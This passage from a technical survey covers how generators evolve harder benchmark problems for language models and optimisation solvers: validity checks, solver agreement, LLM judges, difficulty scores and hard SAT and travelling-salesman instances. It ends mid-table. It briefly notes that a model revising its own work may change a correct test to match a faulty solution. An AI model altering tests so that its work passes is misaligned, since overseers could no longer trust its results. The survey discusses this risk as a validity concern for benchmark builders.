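### Old tests and new tests

GeneBench's operators are supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, so the original tests can expose a faulty operator, but only on the inputs they contain. Suppose an operator replaces a loop over a list with a function that calls itself once for each element. By default, Python stops such a function after about 1,000 nested calls, so the rewritten program would pass a test on a list of ten elements but crash on a list of 5,000. This does little harm while the benchmark grades answers only on the tested inputs, but the two programs are not equivalent.

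A new task has no existing tests, so in InfoSynth the model that creates the task also writes its solution and tests. Garg and colleagues run the solution against the tests in an isolated environment and return the results to the model, along with the history of its earlier attempts. The model revises its work until every test passes or it reaches the limit on attempts. Five rounds of this feedback increased the number of solution-test pairs that passed by 20%, though rounds after the third added little.

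When a solution passes its tests, the two agree, but the model can edit either one and may have changed a correct test to match a faulty solution. The tests execute 99% to 100% of the lines in the solutions, but a line can run and still produce a wrong result. Garg and colleagues therefore checked 100 problems from each of their six datasets by hand. In each dataset, they judged 96% to 98% of the problems fully correct and consistent with their statements. Over all 600 problems the rate is 97%, with a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way.

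This rate describes only the problems that survived the filters. With seeds from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, 16% to 18% of the generated problems survived. Some of the rejected problems were probably good. For example, the evolver could often write a correct program for a quantity such as the $n$th Delannoy number, which counts paths through a grid, but could not supply the exact values that the tests needed. A filter based on the evolver's own tests favours problems that the evolver can easily check.

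Ambiguous statements can pass these tests too, because the same model wrote the problem and the solution, so the solution can rely on details missing from the statement. In InfoSynth's last step, a model adds such details, such as what to return for an empty list. Before this step, o4-mini solved 66.58% of the MBPP seeds and 58.26% of the problems from mixed mutations. After Garg and colleagues applied the step to both sets, it solved about 70% of each, so the apparent eight-point difference in difficulty disappeared. The added details may also have served as hints, but the pass rate on the seeds rose much less after the same treatment. The pass rate on problems from harder-only mutation rose by about 15 points, but those problems remained harder than the seeds.

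### Agreement between separate solvers

*BenchEvolver* takes its expected outputs from the new reference program, so the two always match, even if both are wrong. The program may still solve a different task from the one in the problem statement. To check this, *BenchEvolver* compares the reference program with two other solvers that work from the statement alone. One is a simple but slow brute-force program that tries every possibility. The other, called an oracle, is a language model that gives its own outputs for the public examples.

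If all three agree on the public examples, the candidate moves on. If they disagree, which one differs indicates what to repair. If the brute-force program differs from the other two, it probably has a bug. If the reference program differs, either it is wrong or the statement describes a different task. The brute-force program next runs on the hidden tests, where any difference from the reference program's output is a counterexample. The generator allows each candidate three repairs in total before rejecting it.

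Brute force often takes too long on large inputs, and BenchEvolver does not count a timeout as a disagreement. When brute force times out, the reference program alone determines the expected output, so an error that appears only on large inputs would go unnoticed. Large inputs also distinguish fast algorithms from slow ones, which means that much of the intended difficulty depends on the least-checked tests.

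Test inputs can also cause errors. If the generator produces an input that breaks the rules in the problem statement, the reference program may still return something, and the benchmark will record it as the correct output. BenchEvolver's prompt for writing test generators includes a warning about this and requires a function that checks every input against the stated limits.

Agreement between solvers is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the solvers are more independent. Suppose two solvers each get 10% of problems wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of problems, and they give the same wrong answer on fewer still. But if half of each solver's errors come from misreading the statement in the same way, they agree on a wrong answer for at least 5% of problems. Showing the solvers different information, as BenchEvolver does, reduces this risk but does not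 remove it when one language model writes all the code.

Scientific programming tasks rarely have a brute-force solution, so BenchEvolver uses a looser check. A model writes up to three solutions from the problem statement alone, and the candidate task passes if the best one succeeds on at least half of the tests. A stricter threshold would exclude hard problems along with unclear ones. The paper presents this check as a way to find gaps in the statement, not as proof of scientific correctness, since the model may make the same numerical mistakes as in the reference solution it wrote.

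Answers are more reliable when a program can check every possibility. MetaBench-Harness requires a program that recomputes the answer to each evolved mathematics problem, and rejects the problem if the two answers differ. One of its problems is to count the ways to place chips on a board of three rows and five columns under certain conditions. A program can try every placement, so its count is correct unless the conditions it applies differ from those in the problem statement.

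### Judgement by a language model

In BenchEvolver, Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding tool Claude Code, checked the accepted problems and judged 97.7% valid when the solution came first and 79.3% when the statement came first. The share of invalid problems was about nine times as high with the statement-first method. This comparison is more reliable than either rate alone because the same model judged both sets, so any general leniency would affect both. The solution-first rate was 97.7% with GPT-5.4-mini as the evolver, but 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.9% with Gemini 3 Flash.

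People played a larger part in LiveCodeBench-Plus, a set of 91 problems of which BenchEvolver generated 64. Human reviewers checked every evolved problem for correctness. The set also excludes problems that a panel of eight models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. When a model passes all the hidden tests after seeing only the statement, that is strong evidence that the statement, the reference solution and the tests describe the same task. However, the 5% cutoff also discards any valid problem that none of the models can solve yet.

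In MetaBench-Harness, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compare each evolved task with its seed and answer yes or no on three criteria. It had to answer no if any fault affected correctness, solvability or security. The table shows the percentage of tasks that received a yes and how often people agreed with its answers on a sample.

| Criterion | Coding, final round | Coding, all rounds | Mathematics, final round | Mathematics, all rounds | Human agreement |
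|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness: the task is consistent and develops its seed | 95 | 91 | 90 | 83 | 85 |
| Competency: it tests the intended ability, with no shortcut | 78 | 61 | 80 | 78 | 68 |
| Robustness: the grader separates right answers from wrong ones | 90 | 62 | 93 | 69 | 85 |
| All three (for people, overall agreement) | 70 | 44 | 70 | 49 | 80 |

By this standard, 30% of the tasks in each finished benchmark have at least one serious fault. A shortcut can raise scores by making a task easier than intended, while a contradictory statement or a poor grader can lower them by causing correct answers to fail.

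The competency verdicts are the least certain. Chen and colleagues measured 68% agreement between the judge and human reviewers, which is what chance would produce if each approved 80% of tasks at random ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). The figure would be better than chance if people approved far fewer tasks than that. But careful people may disagree about whether a problem requires genuine reasoning, and a language model's approval does not settle the question.

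A grader can be faulty even when the problem is sound. In the first coding round of MetaBench-Harness, 121 of 180 answers failed because of their format, such as explanatory text around the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.300 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.258, which made the benchmark look very hard. The scores rose to 0.948 and 0.591 once the harness required explicit answer markers. The search found the fault because it recorded why each answer had failed. A generator that used only pass rates could have kept those tasks because they appeared difficult.

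### How errors build up, and how to stop them

An error rate that is tolerable in one round compounds over many. Suppose 97% of the offspring of valid parents are valid, broken parents have only broken offspring, and nothing catches the errors. The valid share after $g$ rounds is then $0.97^g$, which is 74% after ten rounds and 22% after fifty. If a check catches nine out of ten new errors and never rejects a valid problem, about 97% are still valid after ten rounds. Selection for difficulty makes the check less effective, because it favors the broken problems that slip through, which tend to look hard.

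How far an error spreads also depends on whether offspring inherit their parent's answer. If they do, a wrong answer passes to every descendant. BenchEvolver instead computes new expected outputs for each descendant and checks them against the new problem statement, so a later mutation may remove an old mistake.

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves mathematics problems for training a model, and the same model rewrites the problems while it learns from them. It keeps the old answer when it changes a problem's setting or adds an irrelevant sentence, but must solve the new problem itself when it changes the mathematics.

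In one of the paper's examples, the original problem describes a fog bank that covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes. The city is 72 miles across, so the fog takes 2,048 minutes to cover it. In the model's altered version, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes, and its speed "decreases uniformly" to half of that by the far side of the city. The model's answer of 384 minutes is correct if the speed falls evenly over time, because the average speed is then three-quarters of the starting speed. If the speed falls evenly with distance, the crossing takes about 399 minutes. The wording allows both readings, but a solver who chose the second would be marked wrong.

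To limit such errors, Röpke and colleagues count how many mutations separate each problem from its seed, and choose heavily mutated problems less often as parents. They also regularly replace a small part of the collection with clean problems from the seed set. A simple calculation shows why this helps. If a tenth of the population returns to clean seeds at each step and 3% of the other valid problems break, the valid share never falls below about 79%:

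$$v=0.1+0.9\times0.97\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx0.79$$

Many errors remain, so the refresh cannot replace checking each new problem. It also brings back published problems, which suits a training set better than a benchmark meant to be new.

*DÉJÀQ* also uses a score to decide which problems stay. The score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the model's attempts that match the recorded answer. It is highest when the model solves a problem half the time and zero when it never does, so an unsolvable problem is soon dropped. But a problem with a wrong recorded answer can survive if the model often makes the same mistake. If 30% of its attempts match the wrong answer, the problem scores 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. Such a match is more likely when the same model also wrote the recorded answer.

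A stricter test would be a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would reject a false step even if a majority vote or a persuasive explanation supported it. The hats problem, for instance, becomes the theorem that any five numbers satisfying the five equations give 11 hats. A generator could let a language model change the theorem freely and keep only versions that come with a checked proof.

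Such a proof guarantees only the formal theorem, so someone still has to ensure that the theorem matches the words of the problem. Contradictory conditions are also a risk, because any statement can be proved from them. If the formal version of the hats problem included the false claim that milk bottles and hats together equal the cups, a checker would accept a proof that there are 11 hats and another that there are 500. The generator must therefore prove that some set of values satisfies all the conditions. This would be easy in EvolMathEval, since the algorithm chose the values at the start.

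## How difficulty is measured and raised

After an evolved problem passes its validity checks, the generator uses a fitness function to judge whether it is hard enough to keep. The function can score the problem's wording, the structure of a program inside it, or target models' failures on it. Wording and structure take little compute to measure but are only loosely related to difficulty. Failures are direct evidence of difficulty, but only for the models tested, and collecting them takes many model runs.

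| Basis of the score | Used in | Cost per candidate | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | EvolMathEval | Text analysis and one call to a referee model | The text resembles texts on which models did badly |
| Structure of a program | GeneBench | Program analysis | The code is complex according to a stated formula |
| Failures of target models | BenchEvolver, MetaBench-Harness | One or more attempts by each target model | These models failed this often under these conditions |

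### Features of the text

EvolMathEval combines eight features of a problem into one score. A program measures seven of them, and a language model acting as referee rates the problem's difficulty from 0 to 10. To set the weights, Wang and colleagues compared each feature with the accuracy of models on the problems:

$$w_i=-\frac{r_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j |r_j(1-p_j)|},\qquad S=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation between feature $i$ and accuracy, and $p_i$ is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong by chance. $f_i$ is the feature's value on a common scale, and $S$ is the problem's score. The minus sign gives a positive weight to any feature associated with lower accuracy.

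| Feature | Weight | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text without mathematical terms | +0.19 | 0.009 |
| Variety of words | +0.15 | 0.039 |
| Number of words | +0.09 | 0.170 |
| Depth of the sentence structure | +0.05 | 0.350 |
| School grade needed to read the text | −0.10 | 0.130 |
| Referee's difficulty rating | −0.13 | 0.064 |
| Number of variables | −0.15 | 0.043 |
| Number of equations | −0.15 | 0.040 |

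The score gives the largest weight to irrelevant text, while extra equations and a high rating from the referee both lower it. The referee's ratings were a poor guide to difficulty. On a scale where 10 means the hardest university-level problems, the referee gave 9.5 to a problem about shop prices that included a line about spacecraft. Such a problem is a small system of linear equations presented as a story.

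Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and a problem starts at 0.5 on all of them. A mutation that adds a long story, raising the share of non-mathematical text to the top of its range, raises the score by about 0.10. A mutation that adds a necessary unknown and an equation, raising both counts to the top of their ranges, lowers the score by 0.15. A generator that bred from the highest-scoring problems for many rounds would therefore favour long stories containing small systems of equations.

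The negative weight for equations doesn't show that longer systems are easier to solve, because every seed in the standard setting has five equations and five unknowns, and much of the variation in these counts must therefore come from what the operators add. Perhaps models ignore an exact but useless equation more easily than a vague hint. The correlations are also weak. If the fit used 300 problems, the size of the main benchmark, a $p$ of 0.009 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, which explains roughly 2% of the variation in accuracy.

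EvolMathEval applies little selection pressure to the score, because it uses the score only to choose problems for a second and final round of evolution. It sends back problems that score below −0.5 or fall in the lowest 1% on any single feature. The −0.5 threshold is hard to interpret, because with the published weights and features that run from 0 to 1, the lowest possible score is −0.53 and almost every problem would pass. Wang and colleagues presumably scaled the scores differently. The scaling also depends on the highest and lowest values in the current population, so the same problem can score differently in another batch.

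### How well the text score worked

After one round of evolution, Wang and colleagues used the score to split the problems into an easy set and a hard set, then evolved the easy set a second time. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Easy, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.0 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 49.2 |
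| GPT-o3 | 71.9 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 54.3 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.3 | 23.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 25.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 47.7 | 40.5 | 27.4 |

All ten models did worse on the hard set, so the score carries some information about difficulty. But the average gap is only 7 points, and for DeepSeek-R1 it is less than 1. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same problems.

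The second round lowered average accuracy on the easy set by 20 points, nearly three times the gap between the easy and hard sets. Nine of the ten models did worse on the re-evolved problems than on the hard ones. The exception, Gemini-2.5-Pro, did slightly better on the re-evolved problems, but still scored 13 points lower than on the easy set. The operators therefore raised difficulty much more effectively than the score detected it. Wang and colleagues did not re-evolve a random selection of problems for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether choosing problems by score helped.

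Kimi-K2's fall from 54% to zero needs another explanation, since it still solved 41% of the problems in the benchmark produced by two full rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that its training to use fewer tokens keeps it from reasoning long enough. If so, it scored zero more because its reasoning was too short than because any step was too difficult. Across the 12 models in their main experiment, average accuracy was 38% after one generation and 33% after two.

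### The structure of a program

GeneBench measures how complex a program is compared with real software. Chen and colleagues use seven counts, including the number of independent paths through the program, levels of nesting, calls to outside libraries, and advanced constructs such as threads. They divide each count $C_i$ by its average $CT_i$ in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, and cap the result at 1. The mean of the seven results is the relative complexity:

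$$RC=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\min\!\left(\frac{C_i}{CT_i},\,1\right)$$

Relative readability uses 13 measures, such as the numbers of lines, variables and loops, and compares each one with its own SWE-Bench average:

$$RR=\frac{1}{13}\sum_{i=1}^{13}\max\!\left(1-\frac{R_i}{RT_i},\,0\right)$$

This second score is high when a program is shorter and simpler than typical real code. A score near zero means the program is about as hard to read as real software, not that it is unreadable.

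To see how the two scores interact, suppose that complexity has only two counts, library calls and levels of nesting, with real-world averages of 5 and 4. Readability depends only on the number of lines, which averages 200. A program of 20 lines with no library calls and one level of nesting then has these scores:

$$RC=\frac{0/5+1/4}{2}=0.125,\qquad RR=1-\frac{20}{200}=0.90$$

Two library calls on two new lines raise the complexity to 0.325 and lower the readability only to 0.89. The complexity rises just as much if the program doesn't use their results. As with the text score, material that doesn't affect the answer can therefore raise the score. In the full system, the operators that add nesting, threads and decorators contribute most to complexity.

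Greater complexity usually makes a program less readable, so GeneBench looks for the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. Suppose A has a complexity of 0.30 and a readability of 0.60, B has 0.25 and 0.70, and C has 0.20 and 0.65. B beats C on both scores, so C is not on the front. A is more complex than B but less readable, so both stay. GeneBench breeds from the most complex fifth of the front and keeps the most complex candidate at the end.

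The most complex candidate is always on the front unless an equally complex candidate is more readable, so readability hardly affects the final choice. It matters more during the search, because GeneBench discards any offspring that reaches the real-world average on any readability measure. It also discards offspring that score worse than the original on Pylint, a program that checks coding style.

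With an hour's search budget, the programs' average relative complexity rose from 0.08 to 0.21, about a fifth of the maximum, while readability fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues report a 298% rise in complexity, but this is an average of the percentage increases on four benchmarks, one of which started at 0.02 and rose by 650%.

Programs that a model solved before evolution but failed afterwards were more complex than those it still solved. But how much scores fell depends heavily on the model and the task. Averaged over the tasks, CodeLlama-13B lost 51% of its score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 7%. Two of the tasks used the same 200 short programs, with the same complexity, but models lost an average of 15% when they had to find an input that produces a given output and 24% when they had to predict the output.

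GeneBench doesn't use the tested models' failures to choose its programs, so these falls are an independent test of its score. New models also don't change the score. A program with a relative complexity of 0.21 will have the same score in ten years, whether or not models still find it difficult.

### Counting failures

BenchEvolver gives each valid candidate to its target models and calculates their pass rate. With $J$ target models and $K$ attempts by each, the pass rate is

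$$a=\frac{\text{number of successful attempts}}{J\times K}$$

An attempt succeeds only if the model's program passes every hidden test. Usually, two models make four attempts each. The generator converts the pass rate into a difficulty level, with higher levels for lower pass rates, and accepts a new problem only if it is at least one level above the seed. It stops working on a seed when it reaches level 5, after ten candidates, after three accepted problems, or after four rejections in a row.

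Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate. If the models solve a problem 70% of the time and their attempts are independent, they will succeed in at most four of eight attempts about 19% of the time. The generator keeps problems with low measured pass rates, so some of them will be easier than they appear.

Even this rough estimate takes many model calls. Ten candidates for one seed can require 80 attempts by the target models, and 65 seeds can require 5,200, not counting the calls that write and check the problems. *BenchEvolver* gives this as one reason for limiting its main comparison to 65 seeds.

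The evolved problems were also harder for held-out models, but by widely varying amounts. In one test, 55 problems were evolved from hard seeds, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target models. GPT-5.4's single-attempt accuracy fell from 94.8% on the seeds to 49.7% on the evolved problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 96.5% to 56.8%. The scores of all six held-out models fell too, by between 16 points (Qwen-3.7-Max) and 61 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Qwen-3.7-Max had the lowest score of the eight models on the seeds but the second highest on the evolved problems. This change in rank may be partly due to the selection, which used seeds that the target models solved and offspring that they often failed.

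A low pass rate can also come from unclear wording, so *BenchEvolver* asked six expert competitive programmers to rate a wider collection of seeds and evolved problems without knowing which were which. Average difficulty rose from 1.83 for the seeds to 3.21 for the evolved problems on a five-point scale, while clarity improved from 4.45 to 4.83. This is good evidence that most of the difficulty came from the tasks themselves.

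### Rewarding a gap between two models

MetaBench-Harness rewards a low average score and a wide gap between two target models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. These aims conflict when scores are very low, because two models that average 10% can differ by at most 20 points, compared with 100 points at an average of 50%.

Chen and colleagues set default limits to guide the search. An average score between 0.25 and 0.65 counts as healthy, a task with an average of 0.85 or more is too easy, and a gap of 0.10 or less between the models' scores is too small to separate them. The gap matters because the average can be healthy even when the models score almost the same. In the first coding round, where formatting errors had lowered the scores, the average was 0.279 but the gap was only 0.042.

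The next table shows scores on the seeds, an early round and the final round. The early and final rounds are 2 and 10 for coding, and 1 and 5 for mathematics.

| Problems | Claude Sonnet 5 (target) | GPT-5.4 (target) | Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, seeds | 0.835 | 0.586 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.799 |
| Coding, early | 0.948 | 0.591 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.728 |
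| Coding, final | 0.839 | 0.293 | 0.852 | 0.770 | 0.585 |
| Mathematics, seeds | 0.733 | 0.067 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics, early | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Mathematics, final | 0.633 | 0.100 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

On coding, Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same after ten rounds as it had on the seed problems. The early rounds produced problems that were easier for it than the seeds, and later rounds only reversed that. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning also finished close to its seed score. GPT-5.4's score fell by half, which widened the gap between it and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.249 to 0.546. The search therefore separated these two models without making the benchmark harder for the stronger one.

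The coding search stalled between rounds 5 and 7. One unsuccessful change made the task easier by having a model certify logic it could already handle well. The system then dropped lines of problems that two successive attempts had failed to make harder. One surviving line began with constructing a list of numbers that satisfies an equation. By round 9, the solver had to find an input that makes a faulty checking program give the wrong result. The fault appears only when the list has more than 1,000 entries, an odd length and a repeated value.

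In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 5's score moved from 0.750 to 0.733, 0.867, 0.767 and finally 0.633. The finished set has 30 problems, so each one changes the score by about 0.03, and some of this movement may be noise. The held-out models' scores fell much further, possibly because Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote the problems, which may have suited it. Another possible reason is that the held-out models' answers were limited to 32,000 tokens each. Kimi-K2.5's answers, including reasoning, averaged 14,218 tokens on the seeds and 28,982 on the final problems, so many of them probably reached the limit.

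Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones raised the difficulty. They used the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as seeds.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| No execution feedback | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Feedback, but a fixed harness | 0.817 | 0.767 | 0.633 |
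| Full system | 0.322 | 0.544 | 0.144 |

The evolver was instructed to make problems harder, but without feedback from actual attempts it produced problems that all three models solved every time. Adding feedback made the problems harder than the seeds, and letting the system revise its own generation program increased difficulty much more.

The size of that difference is uncertain. Kimi-K2.5's score on the full system has a reported spread of ±0.217. Two smaller models scored 0.875 and 0.750 on the version without feedback, which suggests that it may have had as few as eight problems. The faulty tasks left in the finished set may also have lowered some scores.

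Some of the added difficulty comes from stricter rules about answer format, which are among the changes in 91% of the evolved coding tasks and 70% of the mathematics tasks. These rules can make grading more reliable, as they did in the second coding round, but a model that solves the mathematics still fails if it breaks a format rule. Chen and colleagues tell the system to reject changes that add difficulty through brittle formatting.

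### Predicting failure from activations

For longer tasks, running the target models on every candidate can be impractical. An attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes. At 20 minutes each, eight attempts at one candidate take 2 hours and 40 minutes of running time. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPEL, a system that replaces many of these attempts with a prediction. PROPEL trains a language model to write tasks for training other models rather than for benchmarks, but running time is a problem there too.

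PROPEL works as follows:

1. A language model writes a large pool of tasks, and the target model attempts each one eight times.
2. A task counts as useful if the target model solves it one, two or three times. For software engineering, the rule is one or two successes in three attempts.
3. A frozen copy of the task-writing model reads each task, and the system records its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally.
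4. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict from these activations whether a task is useful.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains the task writer, with a reward based on the probe's score for valid tasks and a penalty for invalid ones.

The target model makes no attempts during the last step, but Wolf and colleagues run it again afterwards to measure how many of the new tasks are useful. In one experiment, the target model had to work out a Python function from examples and a hint. Training with the probe raised the share of useful tasks from 10.1% to 20.0%. Using actual attempts as the reward instead raised the share to only 14.0%, and the number of attempts rose from about 22,600 to 53,700. For software engineering, the probe raised the share from 9.8% to 19.6% on projects not seen in training.

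The probe is weak on individual tasks. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on useful and other tasks, lies between 59% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Suppose 10% of candidates are useful and a probe classifies 65% of each group correctly. The useful share among the candidates it selects is then

$$\frac{0.10\times0.65}{0.10\times0.65+0.90\times0.35}\approx0.17$$

A benchmark generator could use such a probe as a first screen and run the target models only on the candidates it selects. The generator would then test about six candidates instead of ten for each useful one it finds, but would lose 35% of the useful ones. It would still need real attempts to measure the final pass rates.

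Training against the probe also narrowed the range of tasks. In the function experiment, the share of tasks on the most common topic, sorting and order, rose from 32% to about 74%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this share to 69%, and 17.3% of tasks were useful. A new target model may need a new set of labelled attempts, because the labels describe a particular model's abilities.

### What a generator can state about difficulty

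Text scores and complexity formulas describe only the text or the code, so a claim about difficulty for models needs a pass rate, the names of the models and the test conditions. For example, *BenchEvolver* found in 2026 that GPT-5.5 solved 62.3% of the 55 problems evolved from hard seeds, averaged over four attempts, with medium reasoning effort and a ten-minute limit per call. With only 55 problems, the standard error could be as large as 6.5 points, and more reasoning effort or a longer limit might change the result.

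The date matters because the problems stay the same while models improve. GPT-5.5 scored 12.6 points higher on these problems than the older GPT-5.4, though the two were only 2.3 points apart on the seeds. Some of that lead may come from choosing problems that GPT-5.4 had failed.

Human difficulty ratings don't change when a new model is released. The programmers who reviewed BenchEvolver's problems also estimated their difficulty on the scale used by Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The median rose from 1125 for the seeds to 2100 for the evolved problems. These ratings describe difficulty for people, and a later model may still solve all of the problems. A generator can then use those problems as seeds and the later model as a target, but the new pass rate will again apply only to the models tested.

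## Evolving hard instances for optimisation solvers

Researchers began evolving hard problems for optimisation programs, called solvers, about two decades before anyone did so for language models. Much of this work concerns the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing true or false for each variable. A particular set of cities or a particular formula is called an instance.

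Hard problems are easier to evolve for optimisation solvers than for language models. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, any list of coordinates describes a valid set of cities, so a mutation cannot produce a broken instance. Difficulty is also easier to measure, because a single solver run gives a running time or step count, whereas a generator has to count a language model's failures over several attempts.

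### Solver effort as the fitness function

Van Hemert (2003), in *Evolving Binary Constraint Satisfaction Problem Instances that are Difficult to Solve*, evolved puzzles in which each of 15 variables takes one of 15 values and certain pairs of values are forbidden. The solver tries values one variable at a time and backs up when it meets a forbidden pair. A puzzle's fitness is the number of pairs the solver checks before it finds a solution or proves that none exists. The search found harder puzzles than those in a set of a million random ones.

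Two years later, van Hemert (2005), in *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution*, applied the method to the travelling salesman problem:

1. Start with 30 instances, each a list of 100 random points on a 400-by-400 grid.
2. Run the solver on each instance and count how often it exchanges connections in its tour. This count is the fitness.
3. Pick each parent by drawing two instances and taking the harder one.
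4. Make a child by taking each point at random from one parent or the other.
5. Replace each of the child's points by a new random point with probability $p$.
6. Form the next generation from 29 children and the hardest current instance, and repeat for 600 generations.

The mutation probability falls with the generation number $g$:

$$p = 0.01 + 0.49\cdot 2^{-g/2}$$

About half of the points change at the start, but only 2–3% do by generation 10, so nearly all of the search consists of recombination and small changes.

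The targets were two variants of the Lin-Kernighan heuristic, which shortens a complete tour by repeatedly exchanging some of its connections for others. The chained variant slightly alters the finished tour and runs again from there. The variant with cluster compensation first measures how the cities cluster and uses this to skip unpromising exchanges. Van Hemert ran the evolution 190 times against each variant and kept the hardest instance from each run. The table shows the average number of exchanges.

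| Instances | Chained variant | Cluster-compensation variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 130,539 | 19,660 |
| Evolved against the chained variant | 1,753,790 | 207,822 |
| Evolved against the cluster-compensation variant | 268,544 | 1,934,790 |

The evolved instances were 13 times as hard as random ones for the chained variant and 98 times as hard for the cluster-compensation variant. Each set was much less hard for the variant it had not been evolved against. The chained variant needed only twice its usual effort on the instances evolved against the cluster-compensation variant, while the cluster-compensation variant needed 11 times its usual effort on those evolved against the chained variant.

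The layouts partly explain the difference. Instances evolved against the chained variant had more clusters than random ones, while those evolved against the variant built to cope with clusters did not. But clusters alone don't make an instance hard. The chained variant solved an earlier generator's instances, which had about ten clusters, with less effort than the evolved ones.

A solver can also need a lot of effort and still find the right answer. The chained variant found the shortest tour for 84.7% of the instances evolved against it, compared with 95.8% of the random ones. The cluster-compensation variant processed the random instances quickly but found the shortest tour for only 6.3% of them, so a benchmark that ranked the two by effort alone would favour the solver that usually returns a longer tour.

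Difficulty evolved against one solver can also carry over almost completely to another. In *Evolving difficult SAT instances thanks to local search*, Bailleux changed one formula by first removing clauses and then replacing them at random, and undid any replacement that reduced the solver's effort. The number of decisions the solver needed rose from 122 to 2,180. A second solver, not used in the search, needed 91 decisions for the original formula and 2,051 for the final one. This result comes from only one formula.

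### Worst cases, single instances and planted solutions

Both problems are NP-hard, so a method that solved every instance of either one in polynomial time (time bounded by a polynomial in the instance's size) could be used to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, also in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as instances grow, so it doesn't show that any particular instance is hard. For example, if the same variable appears unnegated in every clause of a formula, making it true solves the formula, however long it is.

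Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei point out in *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) that no single instance is hard in theory, because for any instance there is a program that stores its answer. In practice, an instance is therefore always hard for a particular solver. Most random instances are also easy. A random formula with 200 variables has about $10^{60}$ possible assignments, yet with 1,000 clauses it typically took the solvers in their experiments a hundredth of a second. Formulas with few clauses are easy because they tend to have many solutions, and those with many clauses are easy because they soon lead to contradictions. Random formulas are hardest in between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

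A generator can guarantee that an instance has a solution by choosing the solution first and keeping only constraints that the solution satisfies, much as EvolMathEval does with its equations. Planting a solution can make instances easier in two ways.

First, planting a solution rules out unsolvable instances, where a solver has to exclude every possibility instead of stopping at the first solution. In van Hemert's 2003 experiment, the share of solvable puzzles fell from 100% to almost zero within five generations and never rose above 20% again. The hardest puzzles were all unsolvable, but they were still valid test cases because "no solution" is a correct answer that the solver can prove.

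Second, the clauses can reveal information about the planted solution. Suppose each clause contains three claims, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", at least one of which must hold. Under the planted solution, each claim is either right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Planting excludes only the one in which all three are wrong. Across the other seven, each claim is right four times and wrong three times. If the clauses are otherwise random, each variable therefore appears with its correct value 57% of the time. With 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, a variable appears 15 times on average, and choosing its more frequent value would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

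A designer can remove this clue by choosing clauses in which both values appear equally often. Evolution can also make a solvable instance harder. In another of Bailleux's experiments, a formula stayed solvable through ten million attempted changes, but the number of automatic deductions the solver needed rose about a hundredfold.

### Attacking exact solvers

The Lin-Kernighan variants return a good tour without proving that it is the best. Fravel and colleagues evolved instances against exact solvers, which must prove their answers. They used SAT, the travelling salesman problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem and flow-shop scheduling. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once. Flow-shop scheduling means ordering jobs on a series of machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

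Fravel and colleagues first choose an instance size at which the solver takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on a random instance. They then write each instance as a list of numbers, such as the 190 distances between 20 cities. A search method generates a list and uses the solver's running time on it to generate the next. They tried up to 256 methods from a public collection called Nevergrad and narrowed them down to 20. These include evolutionary algorithms, as well as methods that adjust a probability distribution or combine several strategies. For a new problem, they recommend giving each of the 20 methods two runs of 15,000 trials, then giving the best ones five runs of 100,000.

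The table compares the evolved instances with the hardest ones from a random search that had at least as many trials as one guided run. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | Solver | Evolved | Hardest random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
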